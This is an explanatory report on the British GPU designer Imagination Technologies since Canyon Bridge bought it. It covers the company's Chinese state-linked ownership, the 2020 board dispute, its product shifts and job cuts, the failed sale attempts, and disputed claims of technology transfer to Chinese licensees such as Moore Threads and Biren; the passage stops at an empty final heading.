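# Imagination Technologies under Canyon Bridge since 2020: products, job cuts, sale attempts and Chinese licensees

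## The company, its owner and how chip designs are licensed

Imagination Technologies is a British company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips or parts of chips that do many calculations in parallel. This makes them suited to drawing images and running AI. The company began in 1985 as VideoLogic and has its headquarters in Kings Langley, Hertfordshire. The iPhone used its designs from 2007 to 2017. Since November 2017 it has belonged to a fund managed by the private equity firm Canyon Bridge and financed almost entirely by Chinese state investors. In April 2020, ministers and Parliament became involved over a plan to put people linked to one of those investors on the board, and the chief executive lost his job. Since then, Imagination has released new processors and cut jobs, and there have been attempts to sell it. There has also been a dispute over exactly what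 it gave to Chinese customers that the United States later blacklisted.

Imagination licenses designs for blocks of a chip, known as semiconductor intellectual property (IP), and does not make chips itself. Customers build these blocks into their own products alongside blocks from elsewhere. They pay a licence fee and usually a royalty on every chip they sell.

Suppose a firm that makes television chips wants to add graphics. Under a standard licence, it might pay Imagination $2 million for a finished GPU design, with the software and support to fit it into the chip. At a royalty of 10 cents per chip, 20 million chips would bring Imagination another $2 million. The firm can't readily change the design, and it has to pay again when it wants a better one.

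A firm that wants to design GPUs itself might pay $20 million for an architecture licence, which lets it develop its own processor based on Imagination's architecture, meaning the instructions the processor executes and the way its parts divide up the work. The firm gets specifications and internal documents, and may also get a knowledge transfer programme, in which Imagination's engineers teach the firm's engineers how they arrived at the design. Unlike the television firm, it may then have engineers who can design the next GPU. Royalties might be lower, or there might be none. These sums are illustrative, and real contracts can mix the two types of licence.

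A company can move gradually from licensing a chip design to transferring it. Ron Black, Imagination's chief executive until April 2020, described how at a Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that May, transcribed in *The FCO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK* (2020). The company first grants an ordinary licence. The customer then asks for help with the source code and pays for it under a second deal, and asks for training, which is a third. Later, some of the engineers who know the critical parts go to work for the customer. Each contract can look like licensing, but the customer can now modify and improve the design, which is what Black meant by a transfer. He was describing the industry in general because his contract stopped him from discussing Imagination.

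Ray Bingham, the Canyon Bridge partner who had replaced him, told the same hearing that copying a design from a licence is very difficult and that most companies that tried had struggled. He may well be right about the television firm, but his answer doesn't cover a customer that has paid for the help. The later controversy concerns architecture licences that Imagination sold to two Chinese start-ups, Moore Threads and Biren Technology, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Is Imagination Technologies China's backdoor to AI tech*.

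### Who owns Imagination

Bingham told the MPs that Imagination "is not Chinese-state-owned", because Canyon Bridge owns it and three partners own Canyon Bridge. But hardly any of the money is the partners' own. The company set out most of the funding chain in a written correction to the committee. *How China's State Council Acquired British Semiconductor IP* (Zadro, Tebbitt and Burke, 2025) adds the top link, the agency through which China's central government holds its companies.

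| Holder | Stake | In |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SASAC, the state's asset agency | 100% | China Reform |
| China Reform | 35.29% | China Venture Capital Fund Corporation (CVC) |
| CVC | 100% | Yitai Capital, Hong Kong |
| Yitai Capital | 99% | Canyon Bridge Fund I |
| Canyon Bridge Capital Partners | 1% | Canyon Bridge Fund I |
| Canyon Bridge Fund I | 100%, indirectly | Imagination |

People often confuse the 99% with the 35%, as Bingham did when the committee's chair asked how much of the fund China Reform provided. He answered 99%, and the company later wrote that the figure should have been 35%.

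The correction lowers the share of one state investor, but the other 64.71% of CVC belongs to China Pacific Insurance, two businesses of China Construction Bank and a Shenzhen investment company. Datenna, which sells data on Chinese companies and employs Zadro and the co-authors, traces the bank and the Shenzhen company to central or local government in *How Chinese state-backed investors avoided US investment screening to acquire Imagination Technologies* (2022). When Imagination Technologies (2017) told its shareholders about the sale, it called Yitai "a Chinese state-owned enterprise" that had committed about $1.5 billion to Canyon Bridge. Datenna infers that the Chinese government in essence controls Imagination, but whether that is right depends on how such a fund works.

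In a private equity fund, the general partner, which here is also the fund manager, chooses what to buy, appoints directors and decides when to sell. The limited partners put up the money and are supposed to be passive, with no part in running the companies. Most funds have a fixed term, often around ten years, and the manager has to sell everything and pay the investors back by the end of it. Bingham gave the MPs no such date, but said Canyon Bridge would stay until it could sell at a higher valuation. He mentioned an earlier investment that had taken him 12 years to leave.

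Investors in a fund normally stay passive because there are many of them. A manager with forty investors can risk annoying one, and a manager with fifteen companies doesn't depend on any single company. One investor accounted for 99% of Canyon Bridge's fund, and according to Bingham, Imagination made up 95% of the value of its holdings. The rest was a small stake in a start-up.

Black told another committee in May 2026 how he thinks the investors used management fees to influence the fund's managers (transcript in Beyond the Vote's *China and the UK economy*, 2026). Managers typically charge 2% of the committed money each year, which on $1 billion would be $20 million for three partners overseeing one chief executive. The $20 million is Black's illustration from industry custom, not a figure from Canyon Bridge's contract. An investor who can withhold that much hardly needs a vote, and Black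 says the investors did withhold it: they would "just turn off the management fees" when they wanted something different. That claim rests on his word. Bingham said in 2020 that the limited partners had no say in governance and that he knew of no case where they had intervened in a decision.

### Apple, Lattice and the 2017 purchase

Canyon Bridge had the chance to buy Imagination because of Apple, which accounted for about half of Imagination's revenue. On 3 April 2017 Imagination told the stock market that Apple expected to stop owing it royalties on new products in 2018 or early 2019. Imagination didn't accept this claim and complained that Apple had shared nothing that would let it check. The share price fell 70% on the news, according to *Spurned Apple Supplier Imagination Finds a China-Backed Buyer* (Meyer, 2017), and by late June the directors had put the whole company up for sale.

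Canyon Bridge, the eventual buyer, was founded in 2016 and had never completed a takeover. It had tried to buy Lattice Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, for $1.3 billion, according to Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China*. President Trump blocked the bid on national security grounds in September 2017, after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases. According to Datenna, the US Treasury was concerned about the possible transfer of Lattice's intellectual property to the buyer, Beijing's backing for the bid, and the integrity of the semiconductor supply chain. Bingham gave MPs a similar account, recalling that the Americans had worried about influence because a state-owned enterprise was involved.

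Within days, on 22 September, Canyon Bridge agreed to buy Imagination for 182 pence a share, about £550 million in all and 41.6% above the last share price. Imagination's directors said that no other bidder matched Canyon Bridge on value and certainty. The sale excluded MIPS, a line of general-purpose processors, which went to an American investor for $65 million. Imagination had paid $100 million for it five years earlier. Meyer noted that the US government was less likely to try to stop the larger deal without MIPS. Bingham told Yoshida (2017), in *Q&A*, that he didn't expect an American review anyway, since Imagination was British, but "you never know".

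That left the decision to British ministers, who allowed the purchase. According to Datenna, they did so on the basis that Canyon Bridge operated under US law and regulation. If so, that basis didn't last, because the firm was registered in the Cayman Islands by April 2020, according to *Does China Have Imagination?* (Yoshida, 2020). The purchase took effect on 2 November 2017, according to the announcement by Canyon Bridge (2017), which called it its "first portfolio investment". Some trade reports, such as TechPowerUp's *Imagination Technology Reportedly Shipped GPU IP to Chinese Companies* (2024), wrongly date it to 2020, probably by confusing the purchase with the fight over the board.

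### The board dispute of April 2020

Black, an American who had run several technology companies, took over as chief executive around the start of 2019. He says Canyon Bridge assured him "unequivocally" that China Reform would be a passive investor. In the BBC's *China's investment spree in UK gave it access to military-grade technology*, he says China Reform called him to a meeting in Beijing later that year and asked him to work for it directly, moving Imagination's know-how from the British engineers to Chinese ones and then laying off the British engineers. He refused. China Reform has not commented on this, and nobody else has publicly confirmed what happened at the meeting.

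Bingham told the Foreign Affairs Committee that in the autumn of 2019 China Reform began to argue that it could help more in China if it were closer to the board. It then suggested four names, three from China Reform and one an Australian from outside the group. Bingham told the MPs that "the initiative was certainly theirs", meaning China Reform's. He thought the four were credible, with careers at banks such as Goldman Sachs, but Black told the BBC that they had "no understanding of semiconductors".

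Design & Reuse reported that the board at the time had four members: Black, Bingham and the other two Canyon Bridge partners, John Kao and Peter Kuo. Canyon Bridge therefore already held three of the four seats, although The Register's *Ex-Imagination Technologies boss tells UK Foreign Affairs Committee* said the plan would have given it total control. The plan would have doubled the size of the board and given half the seats to the investor's candidates, which is unusual for a passive investor.

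On 6 April Black and other senior executives resigned together. John Rayfield, the chief technical officer, told the MPs he thought those directors would make it very problematic to sell designs in the United States, and that the company could not succeed without that market. On 7 April Tugendhat (2020), the committee's chair, wrote to Black to announce an inquiry and ask what the new directors were for. Oliver Dowden, the culture and digital secretary, also took up the matter, and the names were withdrawn before the board could vote on them.

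Dahad (2020) credits the government's intervention with halting the emergency board meeting, but Bingham said that managers, lawyers and political advisers had also objected, some of them before the story leaked. When Tugendhat put it to him that China Reform had backed down about 24 hours before the meeting, after ministers had complained, Bingham replied that he didn't know that to be correct. Rayfield, who had no obvious reason to protect anyone, said that too much had happened at once to tell how much of it was due to the government.

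Bingham also concluded that the withdrawal proved Canyon Bridge was fully in charge and independent of China Reform. This seems weak evidence, because the partners turned their investor down while their executives were leaving and a minister was watching, and after they had, by Bingham's own account, spent months discussing the idea with China Reform.

Black withdrew his resignation, and the company told staff that it was business as usual. On 10 April the directors dismissed him by phone. According to the public statement in Silicon Semiconductor's *Imagination Technologies Commits To The UK As It Looks To Accelerate Growth*, he was stepping down, but the Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others* (2026) identifies his whistleblowing as the primary reason for the dismissal.

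### The company in 2020

The business Bingham took over was in better shape than the one Canyon Bridge had bought, largely because Apple had returned as a customer. In January 2020 Imagination announced a new multi-year licence that gave Apple a wider range of its designs in return for fees. Bingham called Black's handling of the negotiation "masterful", weeks after dismissing him. Revenue rose 44% in 2020, to $125 million. In May 2020, however, Imagination was still making a loss, and although it hoped to sell more in China, about 80% of its revenue came from the West.

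On 13 April, three days after the dismissal, Bingham, Kao and Kuo (2020) sent the committee a factsheet. They put the workforce at about 850, including 550 in the UK, and said that both numbers had held steady since the purchase, with no redundancy programme. More than 700 staff worked on research and development, which had cost $73 million in 2019, or 84% of that year's revenue. Canyon Bridge had put in $50 million as interest-free loans, which, unlike share capital, are a debt the company owes to its owner.

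The partners also promised that Imagination would keep its base of operations in the UK and continue to set its strategy there. When an MP asked in May whether Canyon Bridge would make its commitment to a substantial UK presence legally binding, Bingham said they could consider it. The most specific assurance in the factsheet was that most of Imagination's employees would stay in the UK. The company had 550 employees there and 300 elsewhere, so it could have cut nearly 250 British jobs, and none abroad, without breaking that assurance.

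## New products, the 2023 job cuts and the attempts to sell

Bingham ran Imagination himself until October 2020, when the company hired Simon Beresford-Wylie, who had been the first chief executive of the network supplier Nokia Siemens Networks, according to City A.M.'s *Beyond Imagination*. He was Imagination's sixth chief executive in six years, as Dahad noted in *Rebooting Imagination* (2021). At the time the company sold GPUs and separate AI accelerators. Under Beresford-Wylie it added general-purpose processors (CPUs), which run a device's operating system and ordinary programs. By January 2025 it had dropped the CPUs and the separate accelerators.

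### From three product lines to one

Imagination developed its graphics designs for phones, where the battery limits what a chip can do. The designs save power by dividing the picture into small tiles and working out which surfaces are visible in each tile before colouring them. They began to move into larger machines with the B-Series of 2020. In late 2021 the Chinese firm Innosilicon used a four-core version of one B-Series model, the BXT, to build a GPU for desktop graphics cards.

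A desktop card needs to support DirectX, the Microsoft interfaces through which most Windows games send work to the GPU. Imagination built support for DirectX 11 into the hardware of its DXD GPU design, launched in late 2023. It also intended the DXD for cloud gaming, where the game runs on a server that streams video to the player. Each core can act as a separate GPU and serve up to eight players.

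The company claimed 2.25 times the graphics performance of the BXT per core, and also 40–60% higher peak performance. Both claims can be true only if they refer to different measurements. Harold reports both claims in *Imagination re-enters PC market with high-performance DirectX GPU IP line*. He writes for the consultancy Jon Peddie Research and was once a press contact for Imagination.

The E-Series followed in 2025, but Imagination published no performance data for it until 21 September 2026. The company says the E-Series runs games up to 54% faster than the equivalent design from the D-Series, which includes the DXD, and does up to 39% more work per watt. Like the DXD, it supports DirectX 12 only at feature level 11_0, so it can't run games that require newer hardware features.

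These figures come from Imagination's own announcement, which Design & Reuse reposted as *Significant Performance Gains Reinforce Imagination’s GPU-First Strategy*. Peddie (2026) repeats many of them in *Imagination’s E-Series unifies graphics and AI*, but the announcement quotes him in support of the company's strategy, so his article is hardly an independent check.

More significantly, the E-Series also does the work of the old AI accelerators. In 2020 customers could license a neural network accelerator from Imagination, a separate block that did little besides neural network arithmetic. Such a block is fast and efficient at the operations its designers planned for, but when researchers invent a new kind of network, someone has to write software that translates the new operations into ones the block can handle. If the design is proprietary, the supplier usually has to write that software.

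Imagination told the trade publication EE Times in 2024 that its software had fallen behind what customers wanted to run, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imagination shifts AI strategy and abandons NPUs*. Wccftech's *Imagination Technologies Recieves $100 Million To “Rise From The Ashes* quotes the company as saying in the same interview that the basic problem was "getting things running in the first place". Harold dates the end of the separate accelerators to 2023. ABI Research calls AI a missed opportunity for Imagination, which stayed focused on graphics when Nvidia began to use its GPUs for AI.

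In the E-Series, the hardware for neural networks sits inside the GPU, next to the parts that draw images, and reuses some of them. This reduces how much data has to move around the chip. Developers program it much as they would any other GPU, so they can add new operations themselves after the chip goes on sale.

Harold gives the AI throughput of the E-Series as up to 200 TOPS, or 200 trillion operations per second. Chip companies generally calculate such figures from the hardware:

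operations per second = 2 × multiply-accumulate units × clock rate

A multiply-accumulate unit multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. That counts as two operations, and it is most of what a neural network does. Imagination ran one of its 2026 tests at a clock rate of 1.5 GHz, or 1.5 billion cycles per second. At that rate, a GPU would need about 67,000 units to reach 200 TOPS, because 2 × 67,000 × 1.5 billion is about 200 trillion. (The 67,000 comes from working backwards through the formula and is not a specification from Imagination.)

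The result is a maximum that a chip reaches only if every unit is busy in every cycle. Imagination says that matrix multiplication can reach 89% of it, but running a chatbot uses far less. In the test at 1.5 GHz, a four-core E-Series GPU produced 150 tokens (words or parts of words) per second with a language model of about 4 billion parameters. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the GPU performed about 1.2 trillion operations per second, or under 1% of 200 TOPS. If the four-core version's maximum is only a quarter of that, the share is still under 3%.

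The usual reason for such a gap is that the GPU has to fetch the model from memory again for each token it generates, which leaves most of its units idle. The units have more work while the GPU processes the user's prompt, and Imagination reports that this stage runs 4.7 times as fast as on the D-Series.

The CPU line didn't last either. It used RISC-V, an open set of basic processor instructions that anyone may use without paying for a licence. Imagination launched the line as Catapult in December 2021 and added a core for real-time control in 2022. The APXM-6200, for consumer and industrial devices, followed in April 2024. Imagination published an analyst's forecast of more than 16 billion RISC-V devices by 2030 in *Imagination’s new Catapult CPU is driving RISC-V device adoption*.

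On 7 January 2025, Flaherty reported in *Imagination pulls out of RISC-V CPUs* (2025) that the company had stopped developing these processors. Imagination confirmed that it had "exited its standalone line of CPUs" to invest more in graphics and AI. The company therefore made the decision between April 2024 and early January 2025.

Imagination also argued that it could now work more easily with other RISC-V companies, which makes sense, because a firm that designs CPUs may not want to buy its GPU from a competitor. Flaherty found the move ironic, since MIPS, the processor business that Imagination sold in 2017, had turned to RISC-V. Imagination still uses a small RISC-V processor to manage the GPU's work in both the DXD and the E-Series.

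By September 2026 Imagination, whose remaining products are GPUs, was calling its approach "GPU-first". The idea is that a chip designer should use one GPU, with one set of software, for graphics, AI and other parallel calculations, whereas many chips now have a separate block for each. Peddie points out that every extra block needs its own drivers and testing, and may sit idle when the workload changes. The E-Series can still work alongside CPUs and other accelerators.

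### The job cuts of November 2023

On 13 November 2023 Reuters reported that Imagination was preparing to lay off 20% of its staff, citing an internal memo attributing the cuts to a challenging business environment over the previous 18 months. The company's public statement was vaguer, referring to "steps necessary to adapt to the challenging and evolving market". Clarke reported in *Imagination prepares to cut 20% of staff* that the cuts applied to every unit. In *Layoffs at UK Chip Designer Imagination to Include China Staff, Insiders Say*, Qian (2023) quoted insiders as saying that the company would cut its staff in China in the same proportion.

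ABI Research later wrote that the cuts had been "blamed on export restrictions to China". The timing partly supports this, because the United States had blacklisted two of Imagination's Chinese licensees less than four weeks before the memo. But 18 months before the memo was May 2022, so the blacklisting can't explain all of it. The accounts for 2022 show little sign of trouble, with revenue of £120.3 million and a profit of £17 million, according to Tech Monitor.

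The reported numbers are hard to reconcile. Company filings gave a headcount of 559 at the end of 2022, so a 20% cut would be about 112 jobs. But Clarke and Tech Monitor both wrote that about 130 jobs were at risk in the UK alone, and ABI Research put the cut at 30%, which would be about 168 jobs.

Employers often put more people at risk of redundancy than they eventually dismiss, which could explain some of the gap. The 559 may also have covered only the British staff, whom Canyon Bridge's 2020 factsheet put at 550 out of about 850 worldwide. A 20% cut from 850 would leave 680, which is consistent with the team of 650 engineers mentioned in Bloomberg's *Chipmaker Imagination’s Owners Tap Lazard to Search for Buyer* (2025). A company with 559 employees before the cuts is unlikely to have had 650 engineers afterwards, unless it had hired heavily or Bloomberg's figure was out of date.

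A mix-up is also possible, because Tech Monitor gives the same two figures, 20% and up to 130 jobs, for SiFive, an American chip designer that had announced layoffs a few weeks earlier.

The November reports counted jobs at risk before anyone had left, so they don't show how many people eventually went. If the 559 were all in the UK, losing 130 of them would have left about 430 there out of 680 worldwide. Canyon Bridge's 2020 assurance that most employees would stay in the UK would still have held.

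### Flotation plans and a $100 million loan

Canyon Bridge originally hoped to sell its shares through a stock market flotation. In April 2020 Bingham told the Financial Times that it aimed to do this "over the next few years" in London, New York or Hong Kong, according to Reuters. The Financial Times later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the owners had ruled out Hong Kong and the other Chinese exchanges, according to eeNews Europe's *Imagination preps for share listing*. By September 2021 the investment bank Lazard was looking at either a flotation or a sale, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Imagination looking at IPO or sale* (Manners, 2021). The company paused its plans for a 2021 flotation because technology valuations were volatile and few companies were listing.

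It tried again in 2023. In September the Sunday Telegraph reported that Imagination had quietly registered for a listing in New York and that Barclays was among the banks involved, according to City A.M.'s *Arm Mk 2*. UKTN's *Chip firm Imagination to float in US in latest London tech snub* (2023) described this as an announcement by the company but cited only the Telegraph. The job cuts came two months later. Imagination abandoned the flotation that year, according to Harold's *A new CEO, a cleared deck*.

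On 24 July 2024 Imagination Technologies (2024) announced a "new investment" of $100 million from funds managed by affiliates of Fortress, an American investment firm. The money was a convertible term loan, a debt with a set repayment date that can be exchanged for shares. If it were exchanged, Canyon Bridge would no longer own the whole company. One of the loan's covenants, the conditions a borrower has to keep meeting, required Imagination to hold a minimum amount of cash, which became difficult as revenue fell.

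| Year | Revenue | What else happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | about $87 million | Last year before the new Apple licence |
| 2020 | $125 million | Apple licence begins |
| 2022 | about $150 million | Profit of £17 million |
| 2023 | about $154 million | Job cuts in November |
| 2024 | $108 million | Pre-tax loss of $51 million |
| 2025 | $65.1 million | A long-term customer leaves |

The 2019 and 2023 figures are calculated from the percentage changes reported for the following years, and the 2022 figure is converted from pounds. The market research firm IPnest estimated higher revenue for 2022, at $188 million. By the company's figures, revenue held up in the year of the job cuts and then fell by more than half over the next two years.

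In 2025 income from licences fell by $44.5 million while royalties rose by $1.6 million, according to Telecompaper's *Imagination Technologies revenue hit by end of long-term contract*. In its accounts, the company attributes the fall mainly to the end of a long-term customer relationship, "thought to be with Apple" according to *Imagination Technologies warns of 'material uncertainty' over future* (Ingham, 2026). Apple would fit the fall in licence income, because its 2020 deal was for licence fees. Without that customer, Imagination earned less in 2025 than it had in 2019.

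### The search for a buyer

Bloomberg reported on 3 January 2025 that Canyon Bridge had hired Lazard to find a buyer. Its unnamed sources said that the fund was nearing the end of its fixed term and that the owners hoped for more than the £550 million ($681 million) they had paid. The owners were counting on Nvidia's success to make a GPU designer more attractive. Lazard and Beresford-Wylie declined to comment, and Canyon Bridge didn't respond.

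Canyon Bridge looked for a buyer for Imagination but withdrew from the sale in the summer of 2025 because of "poor market conditions". Imagination confirmed the sale process only after it had failed. It hasn't confirmed the often repeated price of $1 billion, which appears in TipRanks' *Chip Maker Imagination Technologies Abandons $1B Sale after Trump Tariffs Hit*, a summary of a Sunday Times report.

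The role of the tariffs is doubtful. TipRanks wrote that they had "battered" Imagination's revenues, but the revenue it cited was for 2024, and President Trump didn't return to office until January 2025. Tariffs also apply to imported goods, not design licences, although they could reduce royalties if customers sold fewer chips. In its accounts, the company warned only that tariffs "may create volatility" in sales. Tariffs may well have unsettled buyers in 2025, but buyers had other reasons to hesitate. A price of $1 billion would have been more than nine times the revenue of a company that had just lost $51 million and expected to breach its loan covenants.

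Harold suggests that the asking price and the Chinese investor put buyers off. Any American or European buyer would face a regulatory review, and British ministers could block a sale on national security grounds. Black's legal claim over his dismissal, reportedly for about £200 million, was another obstacle until he received £1.5 million, according to Ingham. Harold still expects Imagination to fetch a multibillion-dollar price, which is hard to reconcile with its revenue of $65.1 million.

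The company also changed its chief executive during the sale process. Chang and Hsiao reported in *Imagination Technologies CEO plans 2025 retirement amidst speculation over links to China* that Imagination had announced Beresford-Wylie's retirement. He told Bloomberg in January 2025 that he had no concrete plans to retire, but by June Didier Lamouche had replaced him. Lamouche, a former head of the chipmaker ST-Ericsson, had been a non-executive director of Imagination since April 2021. The company's profile of him gave his title as chief executive, but Imagination called him interim when it announced his successor, Markus Mosen, in early 2026. Mosen had built up WeEn Semiconductors, a maker of power chips. Lamouche went back to being a non-executive director.

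Canyon Bridge still owned Imagination in late 2026, with Mosen as chief executive and Bingham as executive chairman. The 2025 accounts, which Ingham reported on in October, included a warning of "material uncertainty", an accounting term for serious doubt about whether a company can keep going. The same term appeared in the previous year's accounts. Imagination had less cash than its loan covenants required, and Canyon Bridge put in another $37 million during 2026. Most of this presumably came from the fund's Chinese state investors.

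Imagination says trading has improved since then and a new long-term deal in consumer devices should bring in significant royalties in future years. It also says that "no sale of the business is currently under active consideration". The fund was nearing the end of its term in January 2025 but was still paying to support the company almost two years later, which suggests its investors have agreed to wait.

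## The licences to Chinese GPU designers and the claims of technology transfer

In December 2024 UK-China Transparency (UKCT), a British research charity, alleged that Imagination had begun moving its core technology to Chinese GPU companies in 2020. The Guardian published an investigation the same month. Imagination denied any wrongdoing but confirmed that it had licensed technology to Moore Threads and Biren, which the United States had blacklisted in October 2023. The dispute is mostly about how much Imagination taught its Chinese licensees.

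### The Chinese customers

Innosilicon is the clearest case because it has publicly acknowledged using Imagination's designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology*. UKCT names Innosilicon, Moore Threads and Biren as recipients of Imagination's core assets. Innosilicon's BXT-based desktop GPU, the Fenghua No. 1, is weak evidence that it received those assets, since any customer with a standard licence could have made a BXT-based GPU.

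Xiangdixian, another Chinese start-up, reportedly also used an Imagination design in its 2022 desktop GPU, the Tianjun No. 1. BAIC, a carmaker owned by the city of Beijing, set up a joint venture with Imagination in 2020 to develop chips for automated driving and voice control. Neither company is among the three recipients UKCT names.

Moore Threads and Biren both obtained architecture licences, according to Firstpost's *Chinese AI chip cos blacklisted for developing weapons gained access to AI* (2024). Both also say their processors use their own architectures. That is consistent with holding a licence, because architecture licensees design their own processors, but it makes it hard to tell which of their chips, if any, draw on Imagination's technology.

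Moore Threads was founded on 11 June 2020 and started operating that October, according to its stock-market prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025). *电子行业周报* (Chen and Li, 2025), a Chinese broker's research note, dates the company's first GPU to 2021 and its fourth to 2024. An experienced team usually needs two or three years to develop a new GPU, so a start-up that announces one in little more than a year has probably started from someone else's design. Moore Threads' senior engineers came largely from leading foreign GPU companies, which would have saved some time, but they would still have had to design and test the chip.

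This reasoning applies only to the first GPU. By 2024 Moore Threads had been designing GPUs for four years, long enough to have replaced whatever technology it started with.

### What allegedly came with the licences

UKCT's source, a former Imagination employee, described packages with three parts. The first was the design, support and documentation that any licensee would get. These materials explain how to use a design but not why the engineers made it that way.

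In the second part, Imagination's senior hardware and software architects allegedly shared their knowledge directly with the Chinese customers. This knowledge could save a customer months of work. For example, a customer with the finished design can see the size of each small memory that holds data waiting to be processed inside the GPU. If it wants to double the number of arithmetic units, it also needs to know whether those memories have spare capacity or would slow the GPU down. It could run months of simulations to find out, or ask the architect who chose the sizes, who might know immediately.

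The third part was new documentation, written for these customers, on internal specifications, design processes and verification methods. Verification means testing a simulated version of the chip before paying a factory to make it. It takes much of the effort of designing a chip, because a serious mistake found afterwards can cost millions of dollars and delay the chip by several months. A customer that has the supplier's methods can change the design and check what the change has broken.

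According to the source, Imagination had provided the second part only once before, to Apple. Tom's Hardware agrees that suppliers normally don't explain their design decisions to customers.

In a statement published by UKCT, Imagination replied that architecture licences were "entirely normal in the semiconductor industry". It said that what it delivers varies by customer, and that customers need training to design chips with its technology and, where relevant, customise it "for their permitted use only". It denied handing over proprietary know-how or transferring its assets to third parties in China.

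The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. Imagination accepts that it trains licensees, including in how to customise its technology. It would be hard to teach that without passing on some know-how, so the company presumably uses the term more narrowly, to mean something such as the knowledge needed to design a competing GPU from scratch.

Imagination is right that architecture licences are common, but the best-known ones cover CPUs. Arm, the largest British chip designer, sells these licences to companies such as Apple and Qualcomm. A licence lets the customer design a processor that runs software written for Arm's instructions, but the customer works out for itself how to make it fast.

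The instructions matter less on a GPU. Games and AI programs generally reach the GPU through a driver, which translates them into that GPU's own instructions, so a designer can change the instructions without breaking the software. A GPU architecture licence for the instructions alone would therefore be worth fairly little. Most of the value has to come from working designs, drivers and an understanding of how they fit together. Extensive training would therefore make commercial sense, which supports Imagination's claim that it was normal but also makes the insiders' description more believable.

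Tom's Hardware's *UK chipmaker Imagination Technologies up for sale* summarises the company's other argument, that it would make no sense to sell its core expertise and let customers build their own GPUs. Imagination had good reason to know this. Apple was the one earlier customer said to have received this kind of teaching, and its plan to stop being a customer had led to Imagination's sale in 2017.

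However, the argument holds only if whoever approved the Chinese deals cared mainly about Imagination's future sales. If Ron Black was asked to move the company's know-how to China, as he says, that suggests China Reform had other priorities. But Black can't confirm first-hand what happened with Moore Threads, because Imagination dismissed him two months before Moore Threads was founded.

### How much the insiders could know

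Tom's Hardware describes one person's testimony about the licence packages. The Guardian relied on two people, whom Computing calls "a pair of whistleblowers". UKCT's source may be one of them, so the public case rests on two or three former insiders.

An engineer who taught the sessions or wrote the new documents would know what was in them, but much less about what the owners wanted from the deals or what the customers' engineers did with the material after they went home. UKCT's source also expected Imagination to close once the three Chinese companies had its know-how, but it was still operating in late 2026.

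Alongside that prediction, Tom's Hardware reports that staff fell from 1,100 in 2016 to 804 in mid-2017 and 520 in 2023. The first fall came after Apple had announced its departure but before Canyon Bridge bought the company. Part of the second may come from confusing worldwide staff with British staff, as reports of the 2023 job cuts did. The figures are therefore weak evidence for the source's theory.

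Press reports also differ on how much the insiders claim. Computing reports them as saying that the deals "saw critical AI tech transferred to China", and notes that Imagination rejects the claim. Computing itself states only that the licences involved a transfer of technology. The Guardian reported the narrower claim that the knowledge transfer programmes were broad enough to teach customers how to design rival GPUs. A programme that broad could still fail if the students were poor or the time was short. The contracts and training materials would settle much of the argument, but companies rarely publish them.

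### What the stock-market filings add

Moore Threads listed in Shanghai at the end of 2025, and Biren listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026. Their prospectuses are useful sources because a company can face legal action for misleading investors.

Moore Threads describes all its core hardware technologies as independently developed, including its architectures for 3D graphics and general-purpose computing. It also acknowledges buying IP licences to shorten development, which it says is common in the industry and doesn't threaten its independence. "Independently developed" therefore can't mean that everything on the chip is the company's own.

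| Period | Intangible assets bought, mainly IP licences (million yuan) | R&D spending (million yuan) | AI products' share of main revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 126 | 1,116 | 0% |
| 2023 | 163 | 1,334 | 0% |
| 2024 | 36 | 1,359 | 78% |
| First half of 2025 | 62 | 557 | 95% |

From 2022 to 2024 Moore Threads spent nearly 12 times as much on research and development as on licences and other intangible assets. This makes it unlikely that its later chips are just renamed Imagination designs. But it's poor evidence of how much the training helped, because the value of a few weeks with the right architects may have little to do with what the training cost.

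In 2022, Moore Threads paid 70.1 million yuan (about $10 million) to "Supplier J", the prospectus's name for the largest supplier that sold it only IP licences. Supplier J could be Imagination, but many companies sell other licensed blocks that a GPU needs, such as those that connect it to memory and the rest of the computer. The figures also begin in 2022, so they would omit any payment for an Imagination licence in 2020 or 2021, when Moore Threads would have needed one for its first GPU.

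Moore Threads' purchases of intangible assets fell by 78% in 2024, the first full year after it was blacklisted. The drop could mean that foreign suppliers cut the company off, or that it buys most of its licences when it starts a new chip and needed no more that year.

Moore Threads includes the royalties it pays in "other costs", a category that also covers depreciation and idle production. In 2024 the whole category came to 8.4 million yuan before adjustments for written-down stock, less than 2% of revenue. If any of that went to Imagination, the sum was small. But an architecture licence may carry no royalty, so low royalties don't show that the chips no longer used Imagination's technology.

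Moore Threads has shifted from desktop graphics to AI. Desktop graphics products brought in 71% of its main revenue in 2022 but only 0.5% in the first half of 2025, when almost all of it came from AI. Its fourth GPU generation can work in clusters of thousands of cards that train large AI models together. Such clusters need very fast links between chips, as well as software that keeps all the chips busy. Imagination mainly designs for very different uses, such as phones, cars and desktop graphics. Whatever Moore Threads learned from Imagination therefore probably matters most in its desktop graphics business, which has almost disappeared.

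Moore Threads says it supports ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light, through DirectX 12. Imagination's E-Series supports DirectX 12 only at a basic level. If the claim is accurate, Moore Threads has added graphics features, at least in its drivers, that it couldn't have copied from Imagination's desktop designs.

Compiling the same small program with both companies' drivers and comparing the resulting instructions would provide better technical evidence. Close similarities between the two GPUs' instruction encodings would be hard to explain by chance. Tom's Hardware guesses that the blacklisted companies will keep using "a familiar ISA", meaning Imagination's instruction set, but reports no such test. It also mentions a widespread but unconfirmed belief that the founding teams brought trade secrets from AMD and Nvidia. Even if they brought none, the engineers' years of experience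 at those companies would make it difficult to tell what they had learned from Imagination.

Less evidence is available about Biren. Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO* describes Biren's products as AI accelerators for data centres, where Imagination's main strength, graphics, would be of limited use. The blacklisting restricted Biren's access to foreign technology and suppliers, and the company has since emphasised domestic ones.

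Both companies also had a financial reason to stress their own work rather than any reliance on a British company's technology. Fortune's *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (2026) credits China's push for homegrown technology with helping demand for shares like Biren's. Biren raised $717 million, and small investors applied for more than 2,300 times the shares set aside for them.

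### What ending the licences can undo

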